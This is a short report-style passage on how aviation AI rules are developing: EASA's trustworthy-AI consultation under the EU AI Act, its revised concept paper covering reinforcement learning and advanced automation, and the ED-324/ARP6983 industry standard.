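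The rules are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA says it aims to create a framework that could later extend to other aviation domains. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would carry the framework into the regulations for each domain. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards those domain-specific requirements.

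The technical guidance is also under revision. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August 2026. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human may not be present during operation.

Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Longuet and colleagues point out that it uses "stability" for what most research papers call local robustness. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies behind the standard, were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development.
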